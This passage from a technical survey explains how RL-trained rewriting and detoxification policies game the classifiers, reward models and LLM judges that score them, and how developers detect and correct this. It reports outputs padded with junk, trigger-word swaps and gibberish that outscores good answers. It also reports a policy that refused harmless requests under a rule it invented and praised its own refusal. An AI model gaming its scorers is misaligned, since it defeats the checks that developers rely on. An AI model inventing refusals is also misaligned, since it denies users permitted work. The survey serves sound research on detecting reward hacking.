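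In another, more demanding human evaluation, reported in *DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024), four English speakers graded rewrites of 200 comments from several platforms. They gave one of the top two grades, which were for non-toxic rewrites that kept the meaning, to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's outputs and 40.6% of those from the model released with ParaDetox. On the ParaDetox test set, however, the ParaDetox model has the higher joint score from Yu and colleagues, at 67.83 compared with 54.70 for DetoxLLM.

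The human ratings and metric scores that seem to conflict come from different texts. On DetoxLLM's own data, the source of the rated comments, the joint score also favours DetoxLLM, by 46.08 to 41.43, though people saw a much larger difference between the models.

The 2025 competition was the last in the series so far, as *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists no detoxification task. The 2025 organisers had no human ratings of the new systems, so they trained a Llama model on about 12,000 human judgments from earlier competitions and used it to score toxicity and meaning. Dang and D'Elia's system came first on the classifier-based score for the nine languages with training data, and they report that it fell to third when scored by the Llama model. However, the Llama ranking included the human rewrites, which the classifier-based ranking left out. Among the competing systems, theirs fell only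 to second, and its original lead had been 0.0002.

The ranking of the human rewrites changed more. For English, they scored 0.822 on the automatic measure, well ahead of the best system's 0.742, but under the Llama judge they scored 0.846, behind the best system's 0.893. The automatic measure favored the human rewrites because it compared every output with them. The judge learned toxicity from labels that gave full marks to any rewrite less toxic than its original, so it may score an insult too highly when only the swear word has been removed.

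The largest failure of the classifier-based score was in Amharic, where unchanged copies of the toxic sentences got 0.461 and Dang and D'Elia's system got 0.446. Since the score is a product of three numbers that can't exceed 1, the toxicity part must have averaged at least 0.46 on the copies. The Llama judge ranked the two more sensibly, giving the copies 0.380 and the system 0.614. A policy rewarded by that Amharic classifier would have received nearly half of the available toxicity reward for copying its input.

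## Malformed and unusual text that the classifier cannot judge

Most of the failed rewrites described so far are readable sentences, but a policy can also get a high score with text that nobody would write, such as scrambled words, a sentence that stops halfway or the same word six times in a row. A sentiment classifier has to label this text too, because its probabilities for "positive" and "negative" add up to 1 and it has no output for input that isn't a sentence. It could give each label a probability of about 50%, but in practice classifiers rarely do.

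### Why the classifier stays confident

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested classifiers on sentences they had damaged in several ways. When they shuffled the words of movie reviews, a RoBERTa sentiment classifier kept its original label 84.8% of the time, although crowdworkers found about 94% of shuffled sentences incomprehensible. The classifier's confidence averaged 99.13% across all the kinds of damage, compared with 99.75% on intact reviews.

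The classifier has some reason to keep the label, since a person could guess that a jumble containing "dull" and "lifeless" came from a bad review. Its near certainty is harder to justify, and probably arises because the labels hardly depend on word order. Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled reviews, and it still labelled 92% of intact ones correctly, compared with 94% after normal training. A classifier can therefore reach nearly its normal accuracy without detecting whether the words form a sentence.

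Fragments cause similar overconfidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They could often cut the input to one or two words with little loss of confidence. In one case they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They explain that ordinary training never teaches a model to lower its confidence on such inputs. Their models answered questions or compared sentences rather than judging attributes, but the same explanation should apply to attribute classifiers.

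High confidence on unusual inputs also has a more general mathematical cause. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks that compute piecewise linear functions. Far enough from the data in any one direction, such a network is linear, so the gap between its scores for two classes usually keeps growing with distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The result applies only loosely to text, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and no sentence can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

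Calibrating a classifier, so that its confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary text, isn't enough to make it detect malformed text reliably. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. All three improved calibration, but the model still gave at least 80% of the examples the same label after their word order was destroyed. For movie reviews, rejecting every input below a confidence threshold caught only 36% of the damaged ones. Adding a third label, "invalid", and training on damaged examples caught 96%, while accuracy on intact reviews fell by about a point. But the test examples had the same kinds of damage as the training examples, and a policy could find other kinds.

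### Why a policy drifts towards such text

Training the rewriting model changes the text that the classifier judges, which is a form of covariate shift. Malformed outputs far outnumber good ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens, and hardly any are English sentences. If the classifier's scores vary widely across malformed outputs, some of them will probably score higher than the best genuine rewrite.

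A KL penalty makes a sudden jump to gibberish unlikely, but a policy can still reach it gradually if outputs with small flaws, such as a missing article or a repeated phrase, score slightly better than the other candidates.

An experiment with an argument editor gives a rough idea of how much disfluent text a fluency check prevents. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to make hostile or unclear arguments more appropriate. An edit counted in full only if it passed checks on similarity, fluency and resemblance to human editing patterns. With all three checks, 75.7% of edits preserved or improved fluency. Without the fluency check, only 34.8% did, compared with 65.9% for Llama before this training, while the share of arguments that the appropriateness classifier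 accepted rose from 42.2% to 76.0%.

Some of that rise may be real improvement, because a strict check also blocks useful edits. The fluency figures are also biased towards the full system, because they come from the same classifier that supplied the check. Human raters saw a smaller benefit, scoring the full system's edits 4.46 out of 5 for fluency and untrained Llama's 4.38. They did not rate the version without the check.

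### A paraphraser rewarded for fooling the classifier

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model to flip a sentiment classifier's label while keeping the true sentiment, which would be a failure in a rewriting system. Their reward is designed to give nothing for a real change of sentiment, so the results show which tricks a policy can find, but not how common those tricks would be if real changes also earned reward.

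The policy is a version of the language model T5, which they trained with REINFORCE. For a sentence that the classifier had labelled correctly:

V = p(true label | original) − p(true label | paraphrase)

reward = 35 × V, limited to between 0 and 10, if the paraphrase passes every check, and 0 otherwise

The reward reaches its maximum when V is about 0.29, so lowering the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 earns the full 10 points even though the label hasn't flipped. Training also subtracts the average reward for the same source sentence and applies a KL penalty.

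There are five checks:

- Contradiction: a separate model must give a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- Similarity: the cosine between the two sentences' vectors must be at least 0.8.
- Acceptability: a grammar classifier must give the paraphrase a probability of at least 0.5 of being an acceptable sentence.
- Length: the two sentences must be within 30 characters of each other.
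- Contrast phrases: the paraphrase must not start or end with a phrase like "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original does.

Roth and colleagues added the last two after the policy had learned to write very short sentences and to soften reviews with contrast phrases. The contradiction check would not work in a system meant to change sentiment, because a genuine positive rewrite of a complaint contradicts the complaint. The check would suit formality better, since a formal version should agree with the original.

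For testing, the model produced 48 paraphrases of each sentence with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at every step. An attack succeeded if at least one paraphrase passed all the checks and changed the label.

| Data | Success before training | Success after training | Average successful paraphrases out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (movie reviews) | 14.5% | 85.5% | 19.6 |
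| Financial PhraseBank (business news) | 11.3% | 88.1% | 27.6 |

These results come from the best of three runs, which Roth and colleagues chose using separate validation data. Results varied considerably between runs. Having 48 attempts also makes success easier, but the untrained paraphraser also had 48, so the increase came from training.

Three of the paper's authors then judged paraphrases of 41 financial sentences, without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, 59% of the trained model's sampled outputs kept the true label. The other 41% had passed the contradiction check, but the annotators judged that their sentiment had changed. For example, one source sentence announces that a company will cut up to ten jobs, and one of the model's paraphrases is "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs," which an investor could reasonably read as good news. The 59% comes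 from a small sample and a different search method, so it can't be combined with the 88.1% to estimate how often the classifier was truly fooled.

### What the policy wrote

Roth and colleagues list the behaviours they saw during training, including double negatives and shuffled phrases. They illustrate each with a version of the same review: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The table groups the more unusual behaviours and gives the check that should catch each.

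| Kind | Example | Change in characters | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | stops after "well-intentioned", or after "safe conduct" | −43 or −82 | Length |
| Padding and repetition | six extra "and"s, or "entertainment bull's-eye" twice | +24 or +26 | Acceptability |
| Odd characters | unusual symbols inside "conduct" | small | Acceptability |
| Phone numbers | one number, twice, at the end | +26 | Acceptability, perhaps similarity |
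| Contrast phrases | "although" at the start, "nonetheless" at the end | +22 | Contrast phrases |
| Language switching | "ambitieux et" for "ambitious and" | −1 | Acceptability |

The length check catches both truncated versions, but every addition stays within the 30 characters it allows. Catching padding, symbols, phone numbers and foreign words therefore depends mainly on the acceptability check. That check is itself a small classifier, trained on grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Phone numbers and stray symbols are presumably rare in those sentences, so the check may be no more reliable on them than the sentiment classifier is.

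The similarity and contradiction models provide only limited protection against malformed text. Gupta and colleagues paired each question with a copy of itself with its words in alphabetical order, and a model trained to detect paraphrases accepted 93.5% of these pairs as paraphrases. Their model for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another kept its label for 79.4% of pairs after they shuffled the words of the second sentence.

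Roth and colleagues saw some of the listed behaviours before they had settled on all five checks, so the list doesn't show which behaviours the final version would block. But milder forms did get through. In one successful attack, "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" became "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The output is missing the end of a number, which changes the facts, but it is only slightly shorter than the source.

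A rule against particular phrases is also easy to get around by accident. For a review that complains of "unlikable characters", all eight published beam-search outputs end with "but there is something" or the cut-off "but there is some". This softens the complaint much as "nonetheless" would. Roth and colleagues note that such phrases recur in the outputs for many source sentences, as the leading sentiment words did in DIRR's outputs.

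### Collapse into repetition

Repetition was already a problem in an early experiment on spam. Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a model to rewrite spam so that a fixed classifier would label it as legitimate mail. The data came from the energy company Enron, and the reward had only two terms:

reward = λ × p(not spam | output) + (1 − λ) × similarity(input, output)

As training continued, some outputs became lists of words typical of Enron's business mail, with no connection to the source message. The classifier ignored word order, so a list could score as well as a sentence. At λ = 0.5, the lowest value that Wong tried, an unchanged copy that the classifier firmly rejects gets a reward of 0.5. A list that it firmly accepts gets 0.5 plus half its similarity to the source, so any similarity above zero gives the list a higher reward than the copy.

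Every run then collapsed within one to four passes through the data, leaving only "repetitive, low-meaning tokens". Wong attributes this to unstable training and suggests that the policy may have become stuck where it earned little reward and had no signal for how to recover. The word lists exploited the classifier, but the final repetition may not have, so repetitive output alone doesn't prove that a classifier is rewarding it.

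A recent case links repetition more closely to the reward, though the reward measures translation difficulty rather than an attribute such as sentiment. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite English so that translation systems would handle it badly. After 2,000 steps, the most common word pair in its outputs was "go to", which appeared 30 times, about as often as in the original texts. After 3,500 steps, it was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times. Most of the difficulty measures kept improving as the text deteriorated.

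This happened even though the reward included terms for length, similarity and grammar. Falling below the similarity threshold lowered the weighted sum by only 0.8 points, which the policy could recover if the estimated translation quality dropped by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier version that gave more reward for closer similarity collapsed sooner, and Zogaj and colleagues observed that it encouraged minimal edits.

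The human evaluation used the model from step 2,000, before the collapse. Raters still found its rewrites less natural than the originals (60 versus 67 out of 100), although a language model acting as judge had rated the rewrites as more natural.

Similar faults appear in open-ended generation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own judgments of its stories began inserting non-English tokens into them, and its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58. Training that instead compared stories in pairs and used a curriculum lowered the score to 7.52, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make text more repetitive.

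### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Much larger and newer models can also give high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested general reward models, which score how well a response answers a prompt. They used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train a language model whose responses passed through a fixed token substitution before scoring. The substitution turned ordinary language into gibberish, so the policy searched outside normal text from the start.

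One target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Its scores have no fixed upper limit:

| Text | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% |

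The reward model scored random tokens well below the real answers, so it does not simply overrate unfamiliar text. Under the second substitution, the policy's responses averaged −18.15 before training, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Training made these rare high-scoring responses routine. A second reward model, built on a different language model, had the same weakness. It gave the two kinds of gibberish average scores of +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

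A rewriting policy is much less likely to end up producing text like this, because it starts from ordinary sentences, often has a KL penalty, and is also trained with a similarity reward, which Zhang and colleagues did not use. Length may matter too, since a typical Yelp sentence has eight words and, under the first substitution, the high scores appeared only in very long outputs. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, and the score rose above +30 only with the full 2,048 tokens.

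## How to tell a real rewrite from a fooled classifier

Most of the exploits described earlier produce fluent text, which is harder for a person to spot than gibberish, and a developer with thousands of outputs mainly sees an accuracy figure. Several tests can show whether that figure comes from real changes in sentiment, formality or toxicity. Each test misses exploits that another would catch, so none is enough alone.

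### Undoing the edits

The most direct test is to remove the words the policy added, or restore the ones it replaced, and score the sentence again. Deleting the first word exposed the exploiting policy on Yelp, and the same test works for edits anywhere in a sentence. A program can align each output with its source, undo one edit at a time and record which reversal brings back the original label. In the Amazon review about beef bolognese, the only edit replaced "oven" with "game", so that word must have caused any change in the label.

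Restoring an original word to see whether the old label returns identifies the word responsible, but someone still has to judge whether that word expresses the attribute. If a policy changes "The chicken was delicious" to "The chicken was bland", restoring "delicious" also brings back the old label, even though the rewrite is real. A useful follow-up is to insert the suspect word into a few hundred unrelated sentences. If adding "great" makes the classifier label most complaints positive, a positive label is weak evidence about any output that contains "great".

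Undoing edits one at a time also fails when a sentence has two trigger words and either one is enough to flip the label. The program then has to try combinations of edits, and a typical formality rewrite has about five, which give 32 versions of the sentence. A complete paraphrase has no separate edits to undo. A sentence with a word missing may also be unlike the text the classifier was trained on, so its new score is not fully reliable.

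### Scoring with a classifier the policy never trained against

A held-out classifier catches tricks that work only on the reward classifier. Changing only the classifier's design gives limited protection, since the Amazon noun swaps also fooled classifiers of other designs trained on the same reviews. A sentiment classifier trained on restaurant or film reviews probably wouldn't have learned to associate "game" with complaints, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying one.

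A classifier is less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the absolute score of a held-out classifier trained on different data is hard to interpret. Its trend during training can still be informative. If the reward classifier's accuracy keeps rising while the held-out classifier's stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the reward classifier's training data. This test is less likely to catch a policy that exploits sentiment words, because they are evidence of praise or blame in almost any collection of reviews.

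### Comparing the policy with human rewrites

On Yelp, the evaluation classifier gave the target label to 94.2% of DIRR's outputs and 70.7% of the human rewrites. A short calculation shows why this gap is suspicious. Let s be the share of a policy's rewrites that really succeed, a the share of successful rewrites that the classifier accepts, and b the share of failed ones that it accepts:

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

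If every human rewrite succeeded, a is 0.707 for rewrites like theirs. As long as b is lower than a, a policy that wrote the way people do could not score above 70.7%, even if it never failed. If instead 10% of the human rewrites failed, and the classifier accepted those failures at the same rate as unchanged copies (4.1%), a would rise to 0.78, still far below 94.2%. DIRR's outputs must therefore differ from human rewrites in some way that makes the classifier accept them more often.

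A policy may score higher than the human references without exploiting the classifier. If it writes "terrible" where a person would write "not as good as last time", it will score higher, and its sentiment really is clearer. The test also flags every sentiment system that Liu and colleagues compared. The other six on Yelp, including one trained without any classifier reward, scored between 86.0% and 91.7%, and all five on Amazon beat the human score of 43.0%. On the formality data, none of the four systems reached the human score of 84.5%. The comparison therefore shows that a classifier is a poor guide to sentiment rewrites in general, but it can't show which policy has learned to exploit one. Detoxification scores above those of the human references need the same caution, and a score below the human one doesn't prove that a policy isn't exploiting the classifier.

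Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, score an output's toxicity against a human rewrite of the same input. An output gets full marks if the classifier rates it no more toxic than the human rewrite, and zero if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input, so a lower toxicity rating than the human rewrite's earns nothing extra. In eight of nine languages, all but English, this score agreed with human judgments better than the classifier's plain probability did. The method requires a human rewrite of every input, and an output that tricks the classifier into matching the human score still gets full marks.

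Small leads over human rewrites may also be noise. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) retrained several Yelp systems from scratch five times each and found that the same design could vary between runs by up to 5 points in accuracy and 8 in BLEU. These ranges may not carry over exactly to models trained by reinforcement learning, because the systems were autoencoders. Still, a gap of 23.5 points is far outside them.

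### Reaching 100% by swapping outputs

Tikhonov and colleagues also showed that a system can reach perfect accuracy without improving any of its rewrites. Their procedure uses a classifier to find the outputs in a batch that have the wrong label. It then replaces each one with a copy of the correctly labeled output from the same batch that has the highest BLEU against the input being rewritten. For example, the rewrite of a complaint about cold soup might be replaced with the positive version of someone else's complaint about cold coffee.

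They replaced the failures a tenth at a time and measured the effect at each stage. Accuracy rose to 100%. BLEU against the inputs stayed within the range of variation between training runs, so it did not reveal the problem. BLEU against human rewrites increased, which would normally count as an improvement. The results were similar for all four of their designs.

A held-out classifier would probably not detect the swap, because many of the swapped-in sentences have the right sentiment but are about something else. BLEU does not reveal the problem because the failed outputs already had little overlap and short reviews share many phrases. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that BLEU against human rewrites responds to style as well as content. That would explain why it rose, since a positive sentence about the wrong dish still shares words like "great" with the human version. The researchers still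 recommend reporting this measure, although their own experiment shows that the swap can raise it. Counting identical outputs for different inputs would expose the procedure.

### Counting words

Some tricks look harmless in any single sentence but show up when you count how often each word appears in the outputs, the sources and the human rewrites. Such a count exposed the "game" trick on Amazon. It also suggests that the repaired version of DIRR still exploited product names to some extent. When it made 500 negative reviews positive, it used "phone" 45 times, compared with 6 in the sources and 6 in the human rewrites. B-GST used it 44 times.

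Word counts are most useful when taken at several points during training, since a word that goes from 1% of outputs early on to 20% later is worth checking. Words that have disappeared matter too, such as identity words in detoxification. But a jump is only clear evidence of a fooled classifier if the word has nothing to do with the attribute, because a policy that makes complaints positive should use "great" more often. Counting words can also fail when a policy spreads its edits over 50 trigger words, none of which is common enough to stand out.

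Finding repeated phrases takes a wider search than finding single words. In work unrelated to rewriting, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes using a language model to check batches of outputs for repeated openings. This search showed that one small model began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately".

Some of this counting can happen before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies judges that grade answers to questions, combines how often a policy writes an exploiting string with how often the judge accepts it. In one planned test, the policy would write such strings about 4% of the time and the judge would accept at least one of them about 10% of the time. That would give about one rewarded exploit per training step, or 300 over the run, which is roughly the number at which a policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge.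 For a rewriting system, one could sample from the starting policy and check which odd edits the classifier already rewards, though this covers only tricks that someone has thought to look for.

### Asking people

Human ratings measure the attribute directly, and on Amazon they ranked the systems differently from the classifier:

| System | Classifier accuracy | Human style rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
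| Tag&Gen | 79.9% | 1.98 |
| DIRR | 62.2% | 2.09 |
| B-GST | 60.3% | 2.04 |

Tag&Gen led by almost 18 points on the classifier's score, but human raters gave it the lowest average style rating. The human averages differ only slightly, and each comes from 100 sentences with three raters. Liu and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for DIRR only on the mean of style, content and fluency, so the order of the style ratings could be due to chance. But the ratings don't show the large lead that Tag&Gen had on the classifier.

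A random sample of 100 outputs can easily miss a rare trick. If 1% of outputs contain the trick, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample includes none of them. At 5%, the chance falls to 0.6%. Raters will find rare tricks faster if they also check outputs on which the reward classifier and a held-out classifier disagree, but they still need the random sample to estimate how common the tricks are.

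The raters should also have no stake in the result. Tikhonov and colleagues, for example, list "i dumb their flavored coffee" as a successful rewrite of "i love their flavored coffee". Even impartial raters disagree more about style than about content, according to *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), so each sentence needs several ratings.

### How well automatic scores agree with people

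Because human ratings are expensive, researchers increasingly ask a large language model to judge rewrites instead. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared this with an ordinary classifier on outputs from three prompted language models and some fine-tuned ones. These are the correlations with human ratings of style for English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

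| Judge | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, graded | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with people much better than the classifier did, even when limited to yes or no answers, so most of its advantage did not come from a finer scale. The small Llama model did no better than the classifier, and in Hindi and Bengali its graded sentiment scores correlated slightly negatively with human ratings.

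Other results are less favorable to language-model judges. *Mind the Style Gap*, which also appeared as *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on six data sets. The model's scores had a correlation with human ratings of style strength of 0.46 for sentiment, 0.57 for formality and only 0.25 for making arguments more appropriate. The study did not test a trained classifier on style, so its results can't show which kind of judge is better. For formality in English, Briakou and colleagues had already reached a rank correlation of 0.67 with a much smaller model trained to predict a degree of formality, but they tested it on different outputs.

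Training on human ratings can make a small judge competitive. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings of 14 detoxification systems and tested it on six others. It agreed with human toxicity judgments better than any other method in five of the nine languages, including English. GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language without fine-tuning. The classifier with the relative scoring described above beat all the prompted models only in Chinese.

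High correlations are sometimes calculated from average scores rather than scores for individual sentences. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 for style, based on the mean scores of five models in four styles. Averaging reduces random errors, so a judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable on the single outputs that a training reward has to score. *CLASE* (2026), a study of Chinese legal writing, found that language-model judges were poor at giving fine-grained scores for style.

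All these figures also depend on the outputs in the test. Pauli and colleagues showed this for measures of content with 500 examples, each pairing a rewrite that changes the style strongly but keeps the content with one that stays close to the source's wording but contains an error. In one of the erroneous rewrites, "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" becomes a sentence in which the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. Cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings on ordinary system outputs but fell to 0.01 on these examples, and BLEU fell from 0.57 to −0.17. The Llama judge scored 0.82. Training shifts a policy's outputs in a similarly one-sided way, because it reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

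### When the language-model judge becomes the reward

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform as a reward. The most detailed test comes from open-ended generation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to reproduce those scores, then used the smaller models as rewards in GRPO and the large one to evaluate the results.

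When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum reward of 9, but their scores from the large held-out judge collapsed, which exposed the exploit. Larger reward judges delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

Policies trained with small judges that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning scored well with both judges. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one policy, they found it refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising its own refusal. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in its training and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

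Ordinary validation barely showed this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3 and a 14-billion-parameter judge without it scored 87.8. It would be harder for a rewriting policy to score well by refusing its task, since a refusal doesn't resemble the source, but the policy could still learn wording that several judges overrate. Simpler tricks also work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a policy that collapsed into stock opening phrases because its judge rewarded them even with no answer attached.

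So a language model used as the reward is no longer an independent check on the finished policy, even if it agreed well with people before training. Its scores have the same weakness as a reward classifier's. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had the same model write and grade essays over several rounds of revision. Instead of relying on the grades alone, it tracked them alongside human ratings and treated a widening gap as the sign of exploitation.

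A different language model gives a partly independent check. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of judges with unrelated errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted for about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including across companies. Using another kind of model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised decision models made many of the same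 errors as language models. A judge related to the policy is an especially poor choice, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own family.

In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues examined, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For a rewriting system, those labels should include human ratings of the trained policy's outputs, because ratings of the starting model's rewrites can't reveal tricks that appeared only during training.

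## Updating the classifier during training

Once a developer has found an exploit through a word count or a human rating, they can correct the classifier so that the exploit stops earning reward. Liu and colleagues used adversarial retraining to do this on the Amazon reviews, where their policy had replaced nouns with "game" or "phone". They trained the policy and the classifier against each other, using the policy's outputs as examples that the classifier should reject.

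Some developers replace the classifier periodically instead. They train the policy against a fixed classifier for one round, collect new labelled examples, train a new classifier on them and begin another round. If the classifier is an online service such as Perspective API, it can also change when its owner retrains it.

### The training loop

Adversarial retraining usually goes as follows:

1. Train the classifier on labelled human sentences, and give the policy a reasonable starting ability to rewrite.
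2. Let the policy rewrite a batch of inputs.
3. Give the outputs a label and mix them with labelled human sentences.
4. Update the classifier on this mixture.
5. Let the policy rewrite more inputs, score them with the updated classifier, and update the policy while the classifier stays fixed.
6. Return to step 2.

Liu and colleagues' classifier takes a sentence and a style, and gives the probability f that the sentence has that style. Its training maximises

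average of log f(human sentence, its own style) + average of log(1 − f(human sentence, opposite style)) + average of log(1 − f(output, target style))

The first two terms train the classifier in the ordinary way. The third lowers the score it gives to the policy's current outputs. The policy's reward is still log f(output, target style), so the policy is trained to raise the same probability that the third term lowers.

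*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* calls its system RLS and uses a shorter objective. After ordinary training on both styles, the RLS classifier D learns to maximise

average of log D(human sentence in the target style) + average of log(1 − D(output))

The classifier's training data no longer includes human sentences in the source style, so the classifier only has to separate real positive reviews from the policy's attempts at them. It can do so by detecting either the wrong sentiment or machine-written wording. DIRR's naturalness discriminator has an objective of the same form, but its human sentences come from both styles.

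### Choosing a label for the outputs

The outputs get their labels in step 3 without anyone judging them. One output may be a real rewrite, such as changing "The chicken was delicious" to "The chicken was bland", while another may only replace "oven" with "game". Most systems give both the same label.

| Label given to every output | Is it true of a good rewrite? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not the target style | No | Lowers the score of good and bad rewrites alike |
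| Source style | No | Also teaches that words like "bland" are signs of praise |
| Machine-written | Yes | Penalises unnatural text, but ignores the attribute |
| An extra class for generated text | Yes | Lowers the target-style score without naming a wrong style |
| A human's verdict | Yes, if the rater is right | Separates good rewrites from bad ones, at a cost |

A classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative" can't distinguish "not negative" from "positive". Liu and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem by judging each style separately. Their objective lowers the negative score of "The chicken was bland" without requiring a high positive score.

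A false label does less damage than one might expect, because human sentences in the target style pull the score back up. Suppose the classifier looks at a single feature, which occurs in a share a of human sentences in the target style, a share b of human sentences in the opposite style and a share c of the outputs. Liu and colleagues' objective is then highest at

f = a / (a + b + c)

If plain complaints about food are equally common in real negative reviews and in the policy's outputs, and never occur in positive reviews, the classifier scores them 0.5. It scores a copied positive sentence close to 0. A complaint therefore still gets a higher reward than a copy, even though all the policy's outputs had the same label.

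This fails if the classifier can recognise machine-written text, because it can then reject good rewrites while accepting the human sentences they resemble. In *Style Transformer*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that suggests how serious this can be. They trained one classifier to judge whether a sentence has a given style, and another with an extra class for generated text. They also trained both on reconstructions, which are sentences the policy produced when asked to keep the original style. These counted as correct examples of their style even though they were machine-written.

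The researchers then removed one kind of correct example at a time and measured the policy's accuracy on Yelp:

| Correct examples shown to the classifier | Yes-or-no classifier | Classifier with an extra class |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentences and reconstructions | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| Reconstructions only | 89.7% | 83.8% |
| Human sentences only | 46.3% | 35.6% |

Without reconstructions, the policy mostly lost its ability to change the sentiment. Its BLEU against human rewrites rose to about 22, close to the 22.9 of a policy that only copies the input. The classifier probably learned to detect machine writing, because all the machine-written text it was trained on was labelled as wrong. Changing the sentiment would then have earned the policy little reward, while copying still satisfied the content objective.

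The result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning, because Dai and colleagues passed gradients through soft outputs. Liu and colleagues also trained their classifier without reconstructions, and their policy didn't collapse into copying. They started from a large pretrained language model they had already trained to rewrite, so its outputs may have been harder to tell from human text.

Another option is to compare two texts instead of labelling one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made small damaging edits to texts and penalised the scoring model whenever an edited version outscored the original. They worked with search engines and general reward models, but the same method could teach a sentiment classifier that adding "great" in front of an otherwise unchanged complaint should not raise its score. The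 developer would have to choose edits that leave the attribute unchanged, but wouldn't have to judge any finished rewrites.

### What changed on Amazon

Liu and colleagues ran their second training stage once with a fixed classifier and once with an updated one:

| | Fixed classifier | Updated classifier | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Game" in 500 rewrites of positive reviews | 291 | 26 | 1 |
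| "Game" in 500 rewrites of negative reviews | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Phone" in all 1,000 rewrites | 194 | 64 | 24 |
| Accuracy according to fastText | 83.2% | 62.2% | 43.0% |
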